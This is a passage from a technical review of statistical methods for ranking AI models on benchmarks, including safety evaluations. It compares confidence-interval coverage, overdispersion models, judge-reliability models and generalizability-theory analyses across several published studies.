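With enough runs on a fixed benchmark, an analyst can establish the order of two models that differ by a tenth of a point, but a difference that small may not matter in practice. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated the tests with a margin, counting one model as better only if the data showed a lead of more than 2 percentage points. The rank intervals then overlapped whichever unit they used. A safety evaluator could choose such a margin before testing, based on how large a difference in harmful compliance would change a decision.

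They also tried leaving out subjects on which the models were almost indistinguishable, which removed 27 of the 57. Because they chose the subjects using the same data as the ranking, they split the permitted error rate, with 30% for the choice and 70% for the ranking. Inverse-variance weighting gives the most weight to items that every model handles almost perfectly. Leaving out subjects has the opposite effect, but it also changes what the score measures. On a safety benchmark, dropping the requests that every model refuses would make the differences between models look larger than they are on the full set.

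## Simulations in which the true ranking is known

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the models' true scores, generates results from them many times and counts how often each method is right, including how often its 95% intervals contain the true scores. Analysts can't do this with a real evaluation, because nobody knows the models' true scores.

### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual normal-approximation interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four benchmark sizes, from 3 to 100 yes/no questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short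 of 95%. Bayesian intervals with a flat prior and intervals from Wilson's formula, which is designed for proportions, stayed close to 95% at every size.

The 92.5% is an average over all success rates, and the problem is worse near the ends of the scale, where many safety scores lie. A model that refuses all 100 requests has an observed variance of zero, so its normal interval has no width. A model with a true refusal rate of 98% will refuse all 100 requests 13% of the time, so the normal interval's coverage is only about 87%. For 100 refusals out of 100, Wilson's interval runs from 96.3% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval is almost identical.

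Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. They drew each group's success probability from a beta distribution with a concentration parameter like kappa. On small benchmarks, normal-approximation intervals failed even when the standard errors accounted for the grouping. A Bayesian beta-binomial model that estimated the concentration from the data had the right coverage at every benchmark size.

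This supports estimating an extra noise parameter, but the result is partly due to the simulation's design, which drew the true success rates and concentrations from the same priors that the Bayesian analysis used. When the model and priors match the way the data arose, 95% Bayesian intervals are mathematically guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with true rates from other distributions, some of them concentrated near 17% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on small benchmarks with ungrouped questions, but their coverage stayed close to 95% when questions were grouped.

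### Resampling repeated runs

Those simulations had one run per question. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed, simulates a model that answers each item up to five times and has a true accuracy of 70%. The table shows how four ways of resampling the results performed over 2,000 simulated evaluations, each with 200 items and five runs per item.

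| What the analyst resamples | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole items, keeping all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Items, then runs within each item | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Items, then one run from each | 100% | 12.7 |
| Items, using the most common of the five answers | 0% | 8.9 |

The last method fails because it estimates how often the most common answer is right, rather than how often a single answer is. The most common answer is right more often. With two possible answers and a 70% chance of being right on each run, for instance, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. A safety evaluator who reports the majority verdict of five runs similarly describes a system that takes a vote among five runs before it replies.

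The second method counts the run-to-run noise twice, because the item averages already contain it. In Indeed's simulation, this widened the intervals by about 31%, because differences between items made up only 2.5% of the variance of a single result. Zhou and colleagues resampled in the same way in their coding study, yet their intervals had about the right coverage. Double counting had less effect there because differences between items made up a median of 74% of the variance. With that share and five runs, it widens an interval by only about 2.5%.

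Dividing the standard deviation of the 200 item averages by √200 gave 94.7% coverage, as good as the best bootstrap and simpler to calculate. The spread of the item averages already includes both run-to-run noise and item-sampling noise, so the analyst does not need to model either. A varying-variance model therefore corrects little in the new-items score of a single model on a few hundred independent items.

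### Stated certainty about a pair of models

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated 11 models with known success probabilities on 30 questions. The models' averages ranged from 23% to 73%, with one exact tie. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of results with up to 80 runs per question and compared each method's ranking with the true one. Their Bayesian estimate approached the true ranking in fewer runs than pass@k, a popular measure that estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

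Hariri and colleagues prove that with a flat prior and equal numbers of runs, their estimate ranks models in the same order as the plain average success rate. Its advantage over pass@k therefore comes from using average accuracy, not from modelling the noise.

A better test of the Bayesian method is whether its probabilities match how often it is right. Two of the imaginary models had true averages of 62.1% and 60.8%. After 80 runs per question, the method assigned a probability of about 87% to the order it gave them, and that order was correct in 83.7% of simulations. After 199 runs, the figures were 95% and 94.7%, and after 285 runs they were 97.5% and 96.9%.

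The mismatch at 80 runs probably comes mainly from how Hariri and colleagues calculate certainty, rather than from the noise estimate. They use the absolute size of the gap in standard errors, which is never negative, so its average is too high when two models are close. If the true gap is 0.98 standard errors, the order will be right 83.7% of the time, but the average absolute gap will be 1.15, close to the 1.14 they report.

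Using the absolute gap also weakens their rule for ties. They give neighbouring models different ranks when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which they describe as 95% confidence. Either model can come out ahead by luck, so two equally good models will get different ranks 10% of the time, even if the noise is known exactly.

With few runs, a separate flat prior for every question also hides differences in noise. The earlier pair of models both average 50% on 100 items, but one is inconsistent on every item and the other is perfectly steady. With five runs of each item, Hariri and colleagues' formula gives the inconsistent model a standard error of 1.7 points, close to the correct 1.6. It gives the steady model 1.2 points, when the correct figure is zero. With 80 runs, the figures are 0.55 and 0.12 points, so the steady model looks much less noisy. Partial pooling would show this difference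 with fewer runs, because 100 questions with identical results are good evidence that a model is steady.

Hariri and colleagues also tried using results from an earlier version of each model as the prior. In a simulation with eight models, one to four earlier runs per question improved the ranking when the new versions had only a few runs. With eight or 16 earlier runs, the old results had too much influence, and the ranking was worse than with a flat prior once the new versions had more runs.

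### Estimating unequal noise from a few passes

Neither Bowyer and colleagues nor Hariri and colleagues made some models noisier than others beyond what their success probabilities imply, so their simulations do not test the main purpose of a varying-variance model. When the noise is normal, we can calculate the rate of false rankings without simulating. In the earlier example with two quiet and two noisy models, if the noisy ones, C and D, are equally safe, an analyst who tests at the 5% level should rank one above the other in only 5% of evaluations. The table shows how often the analyst would actually do so.

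| Passes per model | One variance for all four models | Separate variances, 1.96 standard errors | Separate variances, t multiplier | Size of the t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 12% | 5% | 2.78 |
| 5 | 19% | 9% | 5% | 2.31 |
| 10 | 17% | 7% | 5% | 2.10 |
| 25 | 16% | 6% | 5% | 2.01 |

The t multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in an estimated variance. Even with three passes, using separate variances removes more than half of the excess error, and the t multiplier removes the rest. But the multiplier also means that a gap between two models must be 42% larger to count with three passes, or 18% larger with five.

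For normal noise, estimated variances restore the right error rate with few repeats, provided that the analyst allows for the error in those estimates. With item-level scores, this adjustment can be negligible, except for disturbances that affect a whole pass. The t multiplier is less useful for very small yes/no benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues found that it improved coverage when comparing two models, but with only a few questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

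### Borrowing the variance from earlier results

When there is too little data to estimate a variance, one can take it from earlier evaluations instead. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with real results. It treated a model's score on a large pool of problems as the truth, then repeatedly drew small benchmarks from the pool and checked whether their intervals contained that score. The variance here is item-sampling noise between groups of related problems. A small benchmark may contain too few groups to show how much they differ, just as a few runs may be too few to show how much runs differ.

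One pool was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each maths problem template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when he drew ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent did not widen, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates give a poor estimate of how much templates differ.

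Qiu then used 15 other questions to estimate ρ, here the correlation between variants of the same template, and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. With ρ at 0.74 and ten variants per template, the intervals became 2.77 times as wide. On the benchmarks drawn from few templates, coverage rose to between 93% and 98%.

The contrast was greater on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time and used the public results of 129 AI systems. Resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage when the 40 tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same tasks. Using the variance from ten other systems gave 94% to 95% coverage.

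This is good evidence for pooling when the evaluation itself provides little information about a variance, but the borrowed estimate must be precise enough. For pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, estimates of ρ from different sets of 15 questions ranged from 0 to 0.61, and coverage with ten templates was only 76%. The variance may also differ between AI systems. On SWE-bench, most systems had a ρ between 0.007 and 0.073, a tenfold range. A variance borrowed from typical systems can therefore give the right coverage on average while making the intervals too narrow for some systems and too wide for others.

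### How unequal noise changes a choice of experiments

Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, directly varied how unequal the noise was, but his method ranks experiments, not AI models. It is for researchers who have several explanations for an improvement in a benchmark score and want to run the experiment that would best tell them apart. Guo's formula assumes that every experiment is equally noisy. He compared its top choice with that of a formula given each experiment's noise level, using 2,000 random cases per row of the table. Each case had five explanations and ten experiments.

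| Spread of noise levels (standard deviation of the log) | Same top choice | Loss exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 81% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 26% | 80% |

The loss is the fraction by which the simpler formula's choice falls short of the best available score, when both are scored by the formula that uses the noise levels. Even modest differences in noise often change the choice. At a spread of 0.10, where most noise levels are within about 20% of the typical one, the two formulas disagree on the top choice in almost a fifth of cases.

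These percentages do not carry over to safety leaderboards. Under the fuller formula, an experiment can score highly because the explanations predict different amounts of noise, even if they predict the same average result. An evaluator who ranks AI models by their average safety has no reason to give credit for differences in noise, so some of the disagreement is specific to Guo's task.

A second test in the same study is more relevant to overconfidence because the true noise is two or three times the level the researcher assumes. The method picked the right explanation in 100% of cases with correct noise, 99.2% with double and 94.7% with triple, so its choices were fairly robust to the error. The error would distort its stated probabilities much more. With normally distributed noise, the log odds between two explanations are inversely proportional to the assumed variance. If the true noise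 is three times the assumed level, the stated log odds are nine times too large, and evidence that should give odds of 2 to 1 gives 512 to 1. Guo reports how often the choices were right but not whether the stated probabilities were accurate.

### Errors made by AI judges

Reference answers allow a similar check without a simulation. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had AI judges score answers without seeing the correct ones, and built 95% rank intervals from those scores. They then compared the intervals with rankings from answer keys, human ratings or a second round of judging with a reference solution. The relevant errors here are the judges' mistakes rather than run-to-run noise.

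The Bayesian model treats each judge's error rates as unknown. An optional term, a random effect, allows for a judge treating some candidate models differently from others. The table compares the Bayesian intervals with those from the bootstrap and from Bradley-Terry, a standard model that estimates ability from pairwise wins.

| Benchmark | Bayesian | Bayesian with random effects | Bootstrap | Bradley-Terry |
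|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 85% | 85% | 72% | 63% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 93% | 94% | 90% | 79% |
| TLDR (summaries) | 92% | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| Omni-MATH (competition maths) | 56% | 72% | 54% | 46% |

Vossler and colleagues report a 30% gain in coverage in certain cases. This roughly matches the relative improvement on Omni-MATH, from the bootstrap's 54% to 72%. The intervals there still missed the reference rank more than a quarter of the time. Stronger random effects raised coverage to 90%, but an analyst without reference scores would not have known to use such a strong setting.

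Collecting more data might not solve this problem. Vossler and colleagues prove that when judges give only two scores, such as pass and fail, enough data will determine the true ranking under fairly mild assumptions about the judges. With three or more scores, different true rankings can fit the judges' scores equally well, however much data there is. This applies to safety benchmarks in which an AI judge chooses between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Repeated runs would make the average judged scores more precise but would not determine which ranking is right, so an analyst needs outside knowledge of the judges' errors, for example from human labels.

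### Noise that the simulation leaves out

A simulation tests a method only against the kinds of noise its designer included. Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the true success rates, but their grouped questions always followed the beta-binomial structure the Bayesian analysis assumed. Their results cannot show how that analysis performs if, say, most groups are entirely predictable and a few are erratic, as many cells were in the coding study.

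Indeed's simulation assumes that runs are independent once the item is fixed. If each complete run also had a shared disturbance of the kind described earlier, with a standard deviation of 2 points, resampling whole items could not detect it. With five runs, the coverage of the method that performed best would fall from 95% to about 91% on 200 items and about 64% on 2,000 items. An analyst who had tested the method only on independent runs would expect the same coverage on both benchmarks.

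Drawing from real results, as Qiu did, preserves patterns that no one thought to simulate, but only those in the stored data. His SWE-bench results contain one attempt per task, and he treats the average of those attempts as the true score. His simulation therefore leaves out run-to-run noise, so his coverage figures don't reflect how a system would score if it tried the tasks again.

A wrong explanation of the noise can also look right on real data. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, does not record which problems share a source, so Qiu grouped them by subject and difficulty. When he drew whole groups, the widening formula raised coverage from 58% to 95%, as if problems in a group shared a source. But when he kept the mix of subjects and difficulties fixed, ordinary intervals already had 99% coverage. The variation had come from the changing mix, so the formula would make intervals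 far too wide for an evaluator who always uses the same mix.

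## Real evaluations analysed with and without extra noise parameters

Nobody knows the true ranking in a real evaluation, but an analyst can analyse the same results twice, with and without an extra noise parameter, and see whether the models' order or the stated certainty changes. Several research groups have fitted such parameters to real results, though not all of them published that comparison.

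### One kappa for a whole benchmark

In their 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek analysed repeated runs on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. They started from a Rasch model, a binomial model with an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task. They then added one kappa for all agents and tasks to allow for overdispersion. This improved the fit markedly on both benchmarks. The agents' order hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

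A correlation of 0.995 allows more reordering when there are more agents. If this is Spearman's rank correlation, 13 or fewer agents must be in the same order in both rankings, because swapping even one neighbouring pair would lower it to 0.9945 or lower. With 50 agents, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list would still leave a correlation of 0.998. A high correlation over a long list is therefore weak evidence that neighbouring agents kept their places.

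When every agent attempts every task equally often, the binomial Rasch model ranks agents' abilities by total successes. Adding a shared kappa changes how much each cell's result counts, but by the same rule for every agent, so it should usually reorder only agents whose totals are close.

Certainty is more sensitive to kappa. Suppose an analyst runs every task four times, and the binomial model gives a 97.5% probability that one agent is more able than another. If kappa is 1, the variance is 2.5 times what the binomial model assumes, and the correct probability is about 89%. With ten runs per task and the same stated 97.5%, the correct probability would be only 80%. Repeating the same tasks makes the overconfidence worse because the runs in a cell never provide more information than kappa + 1 independent runs, which is two here. An evaluator who ignores this will also run too many repeats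 and too few new tasks.

These figures apply to the new-items question. For the fixed-benchmark question, the binomial model instead overstates the uncertainty if the extra variation is lasting. Buran and Čadek's warning therefore matters most to readers who treat a benchmark score as a measure of general ability.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of model to a security test. They asked ten small or inexpensive language models to find 95 known vulnerabilities in real software, given the files that contained them. Each model made four passes with a generated briefing on the code and four without, which gives 20 scanner configurations, 1,900 cells (one for each configuration and vulnerability) and 7,600 runs. An AI judge credited a report only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the known vulnerability.

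About two thirds of the cells gave the same result on all four passes. Of the cells with at least one success, 62% also had at least one failure. Simecek and colleagues compared four statistical models by how well they predicted cells left out of the fit. Each model's score is the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to the left-out results, so higher is better. "Discrimination" is an extra parameter for each vulnerability that controls how sharply the chance of finding it rises with a scanner's ability.

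| Statistical model | Predictive score | Points behind the best | Standard error of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | −1769.1 | 0 | – |
| Beta-binomial with discrimination | −1774.7 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Binomial with discrimination | −1879.5 | 110.4 | 21.1 |
| Binomial | −1924.1 | 155.0 | 21.4 |

Adding kappa improves the score by 155 points when the model omits discrimination and by 105 when it includes it. The first gain is more than seven times its standard error, so there is little doubt about the overdispersion. Spread over 1,900 cells, that gain is modest for any single cell, raising the typical probability given to a left-out result from 0.36 to 0.39.

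Discrimination adds nothing once the model includes kappa, but it improves the binomial model by 45 points. Some of the apparent overdispersion may therefore come from too simple an equation for the average. A scanner's ability might also differ by programming language. With the briefing, the scanners found 71% to 100% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript but 16% to 62% of those in C. Simecek and colleagues did not fit several abilities per scanner because they considered four passes per cell too few.

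A smaller kappa means that passes on the same cell agree more than independent coin flips would. They write that it means less agreement, but they correctly conclude from the table that repeated passes are more correlated than the binomial model allows.

In another of their results, four passes by the strongest scanner found 65 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading scanners found 68 on average. If the probability of each detection depended only on the scanner's ability and the vulnerability's difficulty, and the passes were independent, replacing the strongest scanner's passes with passes by weaker ones could only lower the expected total. The difference of three is small, but it also fits the idea that each scanner has blind spots that repeated passes do not remove.

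Simecek and colleagues published the scanners' estimated abilities only for the beta-binomial model. Their study is good evidence that the model fits the data better with kappa, but it does not show whether kappa changed the scanners' ranking or how much it widened the intervals.

### Hierarchical models at the UK AI Security Institute

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for analysing evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In their statistical models, the log odds of success for each group of items come from a shared normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. Groups can be nested. One example uses partial pooling at three levels: each AI model has an overall effect, its effects for coding and reasoning vary around that, and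 its effects for single benchmarks vary around those.

They criticise evaluators who average the results and then compare the averages with t-tests. Averaging discards the variation between repeats, and the t-test assumes normal data and equal variance in the groups it compares. Unequal numbers of runs violate the equal-variance assumption, because an average over many runs is more precise than an average over few. They also argue that t-tests need at least 20 to 30 results per group, which expensive agent evaluations may not provide.

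The criticism of assuming equal variance applies to the classic two-sample t-test, but not to Welch's 1947 version, which gives each group its own variance, or to analyses that calculate a separate standard error for each AI model. The binomial models in *HiBayES* have no separate equation for the noise, but they allow for unequal variance because their variance depends on the number of runs and the success probability, as in the ordinary formula for a proportion.

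The first two examples accordingly give results close to those of the ordinary formula. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hierarchical model gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% on 1,257 coding items and 83% to 85% on 6,768 reasoning items. The ordinary formula gives 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. The conventional error bars that Luettgau and colleagues describe as much narrower and potentially misleading show one standard error on each side, while their Bayesian intervals cover 95%. Most of the difference disappears when both show 95%.

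In the second example, t-tests showed GPT-4o outperforming Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one coding and one reasoning benchmark, and the hierarchical model suggested similar differences. Each benchmark has hundreds or thousands of items, so partial pooling changes the estimates little.

Claude's overall score did change a lot. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical model gives about 66%, midway between the two domain scores. This could reverse the order of two AI models with different strengths, but the change comes from the weight given to each domain, not from the treatment of noise. An analyst could get the same change by averaging the two domain scores.

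The third example does include an extra noise parameter. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, on the 165 tasks of the agent benchmark GAIA, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, the success rate was close to 0% or 100%. They fitted a beta-binomial model with one concentration parameter, equivalent to kappa, for the whole dataset. It scored better than a binomial model on WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new results.

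Tasks of very unequal difficulty would also produce success rates near 0% and 100%, so such rates alone do not show overdispersion. But both statistical models in the comparison include a difficulty term for each task, so the beta-binomial model's better fit suggests that particular AI models do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks. Based on this evidence, Luettgau and colleagues recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations. They do not report whether adding the overdispersion parameter changed the AI models' order or the width of the intervals.

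The software is more limited than the paper. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation page *Statistical Models* listed six built-in models in May 2026. Five use the binomial distribution, and the sixth is an ordered logistic model for graded scores. None estimates overdispersion, but users can write their own models, and NumPyro, the library the software runs on, includes a beta-binomial distribution.

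The ordered logistic model suits refusal scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but it has no parameter for how consistent an AI model is. With shared boundaries between the grades, it predicts the same mix of grades for two AI models with the same average, even if one always gives ambiguous replies and the other never does.

The framework's rule for comparing AI models can also lead evaluators to wrongly conclude that two models are equal because one is noisy. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose one model scores 90, with an interval from 89 to 91, and a noisier one scores 87, with an interval from 82 to 92. Under this rule they are equivalent, although if their errors are independent there is an 88% chance that the first model is better. Making the second model even noisier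 would widen its interval and make a finding of equivalence more likely. An evaluator who wants to show that two models are equally safe should instead choose the largest difference that would not matter and check that the data rule out anything larger.

### Judges and annotators who differ in reliability

Extra parameters have had clearer effects on rankings when they describe the judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extended the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise wins. If models i and j have qualities sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that judge k prefers i is

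1/(1 + exp[−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)]).

The parameter γₖ measures how well judge k distinguishes good answers from bad ones. When two models differ in quality by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better model 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. One can read 1/γₖ as the size of judge k's noise, so this is a varying-variance model whose noise depends on the judge. The standard model sets every γₖ to 1.

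In simulations with unequal judges, the standard model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew. Xu and colleagues conclude that more data can make a ranking more confidently wrong. Their simulations support this for the scores but not for the order. The simulated judges compare all pairs of models equally often, so a better model has a higher expected share of wins whichever judge is choosing. The standard model ranks by share of wins, so with enough data it would get the order right, although the gaps between the scores would still be wrong.

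Real comparisons are less balanced. Xu and colleagues had ten AI judges assess conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and used both methods to rank 20 models from 2023. Sixteen of the 20 ranked differently under the two methods, mostly by one or two places. The table shows the top three, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Score with equal judges | Score with judge reliability |
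|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.942 (0.820 to 1.064) | 0.728 (0.515 to 0.941) |
| Claude-v1 | 1.106 (0.978 to 1.234) | 0.725 (0.513 to 0.938) |
| Claude-Instant-v1 | 1.088 (0.936 to 1.239) | 0.701 (0.488 to 0.915) |

If the errors are independent, the equal-judges scores imply a probability of about 97% that Claude-v1 is better than GPT-4. The judge-aware model puts GPT-4 first by only 0.003, which is practically a tie. GPT-4 was widely considered the best model at the time. If it was, the equal-judges analysis gave a high probability to the wrong order, and the extra parameters removed that false confidence but didn't establish the correct order.

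The judge-aware ranking of all 20 models also correlated more closely with a ranking based on human votes (0.996, against 0.970 for the other method). On the MT-Bench dataset, both methods ranked the five models in the same order.

Xu and colleagues report that the judge-aware intervals for Chatbot Arena are 5.4% narrower on average, but the two sets of scores are on different scales. The judge-aware scores span 1.31 units from best to worst, and the other scores span 1.93. When each set of intervals is divided by its own span of scores, the judge-aware intervals are about 40% wider. This relative width doesn't measure certainty about the ranks either. The judge-aware intervals are widest for the best and worst models, which suggests that they include uncertainty about the overall scale, and changing the scale doesn't change the order of the models.

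*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each human annotator gives each label when the correct label is, say, "partly correct". This allows for strict, lenient and careless annotators. The method then calculates the probability that each label is correct for each answer and gives partial credit based on those probabilities, whereas a majority vote counts only the most common label.

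On three of their four real datasets, the new scores did not change the ranking of the systems. One of the three had six chatbots and 65 annotators, and the other two compared only two systems each. One of those two, ConvAbuse, contains conversations rated for abuse and is the closest to a safety evaluation. Its annotators were unanimous on 78% of the responses, which left little for a model of disagreement to correct.

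Five of the six systems changed rank on the fourth dataset, which had only 39 medical summaries and two annotators. One of the five changes just broke a tie. Each system had four to eight summaries, so the changes are poor evidence that the new order is better.

Bonagiri and colleagues also measured how much the ranks moved when they left out some annotators. On the chatbot data, the average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.26 places with majority voting and 0.20 with their method. On the medical summaries, it was 0.50 with majority voting and 0.59 with their method, so the simpler method was more stable. They calculated intervals for the scores by resampling items but did not compare the widths between methods, so we cannot tell from the study whether the stated certainty became more accurate.

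How Bonagiri and colleagues converted the data could matter more than the annotator model. The chatbot annotators chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Counting ties as wins put GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of GPT-4, while the other five conversions they tried put GPT-4 first.

Their method assumes that annotators err independently once the correct label is fixed. That assumption fails badly when the labels are repeated verdicts from the same AI judge. Zhang and Martinez had seven judges check answers against a reference, and used a model to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing which answers were right. They compared a binomial and a beta-binomial version of the model, using human labels to check the results. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, the binomial version's 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the rate calculated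 from the human labels. The binomial version also underestimated the total error rate in all 42.

The binomial version fails because it treats a judge's repeated verdicts on an answer as independent, which makes consistency look like evidence of correctness. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. If its verdicts were independent, the chance of accepting the same wrong answer ten times in a row would be about one in ten million. An analyst using the binomial version will therefore conclude that an answer with ten acceptances is right. But the judge may make the same mistake every time, in which case more verdicts would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Similarly, in a safety evaluation, a judge that consistently classifies polite partial compliance as refusal would make a model look safer than it is.

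Adding one correlation parameter, equivalent to kappa, raised coverage to 90% on the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The intervals covered both the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers and the share of answers that were right. This is the largest improvement in stated certainty among these studies, although Zhang and Martinez did not rank AI models.

The parameter cannot make up for a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The smallest judge, with one billion parameters, accepted 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones on that dataset under one of the prompts. When the two rates are this close, human labels for some of the answers improve the estimate of how many are right but do not help much to identify which ones.

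### Noise that varies by item and by model

The studies differ in what their extra parameters can vary by, and in which effects they measured.

| Study | Extra parameter varies by | Change in order | Change in stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buran and Čadek | Nothing (one value) | Almost none | More uncertainty |
| Simecek and colleagues | Nothing (one value) | Not reported | Not reported |
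| Luettgau and colleagues, GAIA | Nothing (one value) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Judge | 16 of 20 models on one dataset, none of five on another | Leading pair became a near tie |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Annotator | None on three datasets, five of six systems on the smallest | Not compared |
| Zhang and Martinez | Judge, prompt and dataset | No ranking | Coverage much improved |

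No study in the table estimates run-to-run noise by item and by AI model together. The difficulties in the Rasch models vary by item, but they describe the average score, not the noise around it. For yes/no scores, an analyst could borrow the form of the earlier location-scale equation and write

log κᵢⱼ = γ + gⱼ + hᵢ,

where γ is now the log of a typical kappa, gⱼ is an effect for the AI model and hᵢ an effect for the item.

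The *HoF-Bench* results give an idea of how much data this needs. Each scanner configuration has 95 cells, and each vulnerability has 20. Suppose the true kappa is 1, so that passes in the same cell have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that every fitted probability is 0.5, which makes the correlation relatively easy to estimate. The 95% interval for the correlation would then run from about 0.39 to 0.61 for one scanner configuration, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 to 1.6. For one vulnerability, it would run from about 0.25 to 0.75, or a kappa of about 0.3 to 2.9.

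Real data would be less informative. With the briefing, 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities were not found by any scanner, and a row of zeros gives almost no information about kappa. Estimating a kappa for each scanner therefore looks feasible with four passes, but estimates for single vulnerabilities would depend heavily on partial pooling. Going from one pass to four added about 12 vulnerabilities for some models and about 20 for others, which hints that the scanners differ in kappa, although differences in success rates could explain part of that range.

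Whether separate kappas are worth using depends on the question. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the judges that Zhang and Martinez tested had correlations between repeated verdicts from 0.50 to 0.93. Suppose the correlations between repeated runs varied as much across the AI models in an evaluation, because of lasting differences between cells, and an analyst with ten runs per cell used the middle value, about 0.71, for every model. For the new-items question, the intervals would be 16% too wide for a model at 0.50 and 11% too narrow for a model at 0.93, whose 95% intervals would contain the true value about 92% of the time. A single kappa would be a tolerable approximation for that question.

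The same shortcut causes larger errors for the fixed-benchmark question, because run-to-run variance is proportional to one minus the correlation. That variance would be about seven times as large for the least consistent model as for the most consistent one. With the shortcut, intervals would be about 25% too narrow for the least consistent model and twice the correct width for the most consistent one. Using one average variance in the coding study caused similar errors.

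## Studies of the variation that repeated runs do not show

An analyst could estimate every model's run-to-run noise perfectly and still publish an overconfident ranking. All the runs share one prompt wording, one judge, one set of items and, for agents, one *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions). If a different judge would have ranked the models differently, repeating the runs with the first judge will not reveal it. Researchers have measured such effects by changing the set-up.

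### Signal and error

Most of these researchers use *generalizability theory*, which comes from educational measurement, where a pupil's mark depends partly on who grades the paper and which questions come up. The analyst first decides what to rank, for example models, and which parts of the set-up could have been different, for example the items and the judges. The reliability of the ranking is then

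reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance).

The signal variance is the spread of the models' true scores, averaged over all the items and judges that the evaluator might have used. With N items, K judges and one run of each combination,

error variance = V(model × item)/N + V(model × judge)/K + V(rest)/(N × K).

V(model × judge) measures how much judges differ in which models they favour. A judge who is equally strict with every model doesn't change how the models rank, so general strictness does not appear in the formula. The judge term shrinks only with more judges, not with more items. The last term combines run-to-run noise with any effect specific to one combination of model, item and judge. Repeated runs reduce only the noise.

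If the scores are normally distributed, a ranking with a reliability of 0.75 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order 83% of the time, and a ranking with a reliability of 0.15 does so 63% of the time. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, because the signal variance is small when the models are nearly equal.

### Ranking agents with and without their scaffolds

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to 22 agent benchmarks: nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks. On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, it compared the reliability of two rankings made from the same results.

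| What the analyst ranks | Reliability | Chance of ordering a random pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, each a model with its scaffold | 0.935 to 0.994 | 92% to 98% |
| Models, whatever the scaffold | 0.148 to 0.841 | 63% to 87% |

When a model does well because it suits its scaffold, that advantage is part of what a ranking of complete systems should measure, but it adds error to a ranking of models. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a system without reliably showing which model is best.

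More tasks would hardly help to rank the models, since even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, about 96% of the error on that benchmark therefore comes from models suiting some scaffolds better than others. Unlimited tasks would also average out any run-to-run noise that is independent between tasks, so the 0.097 limit applies to removing both that noise and item-sampling noise.

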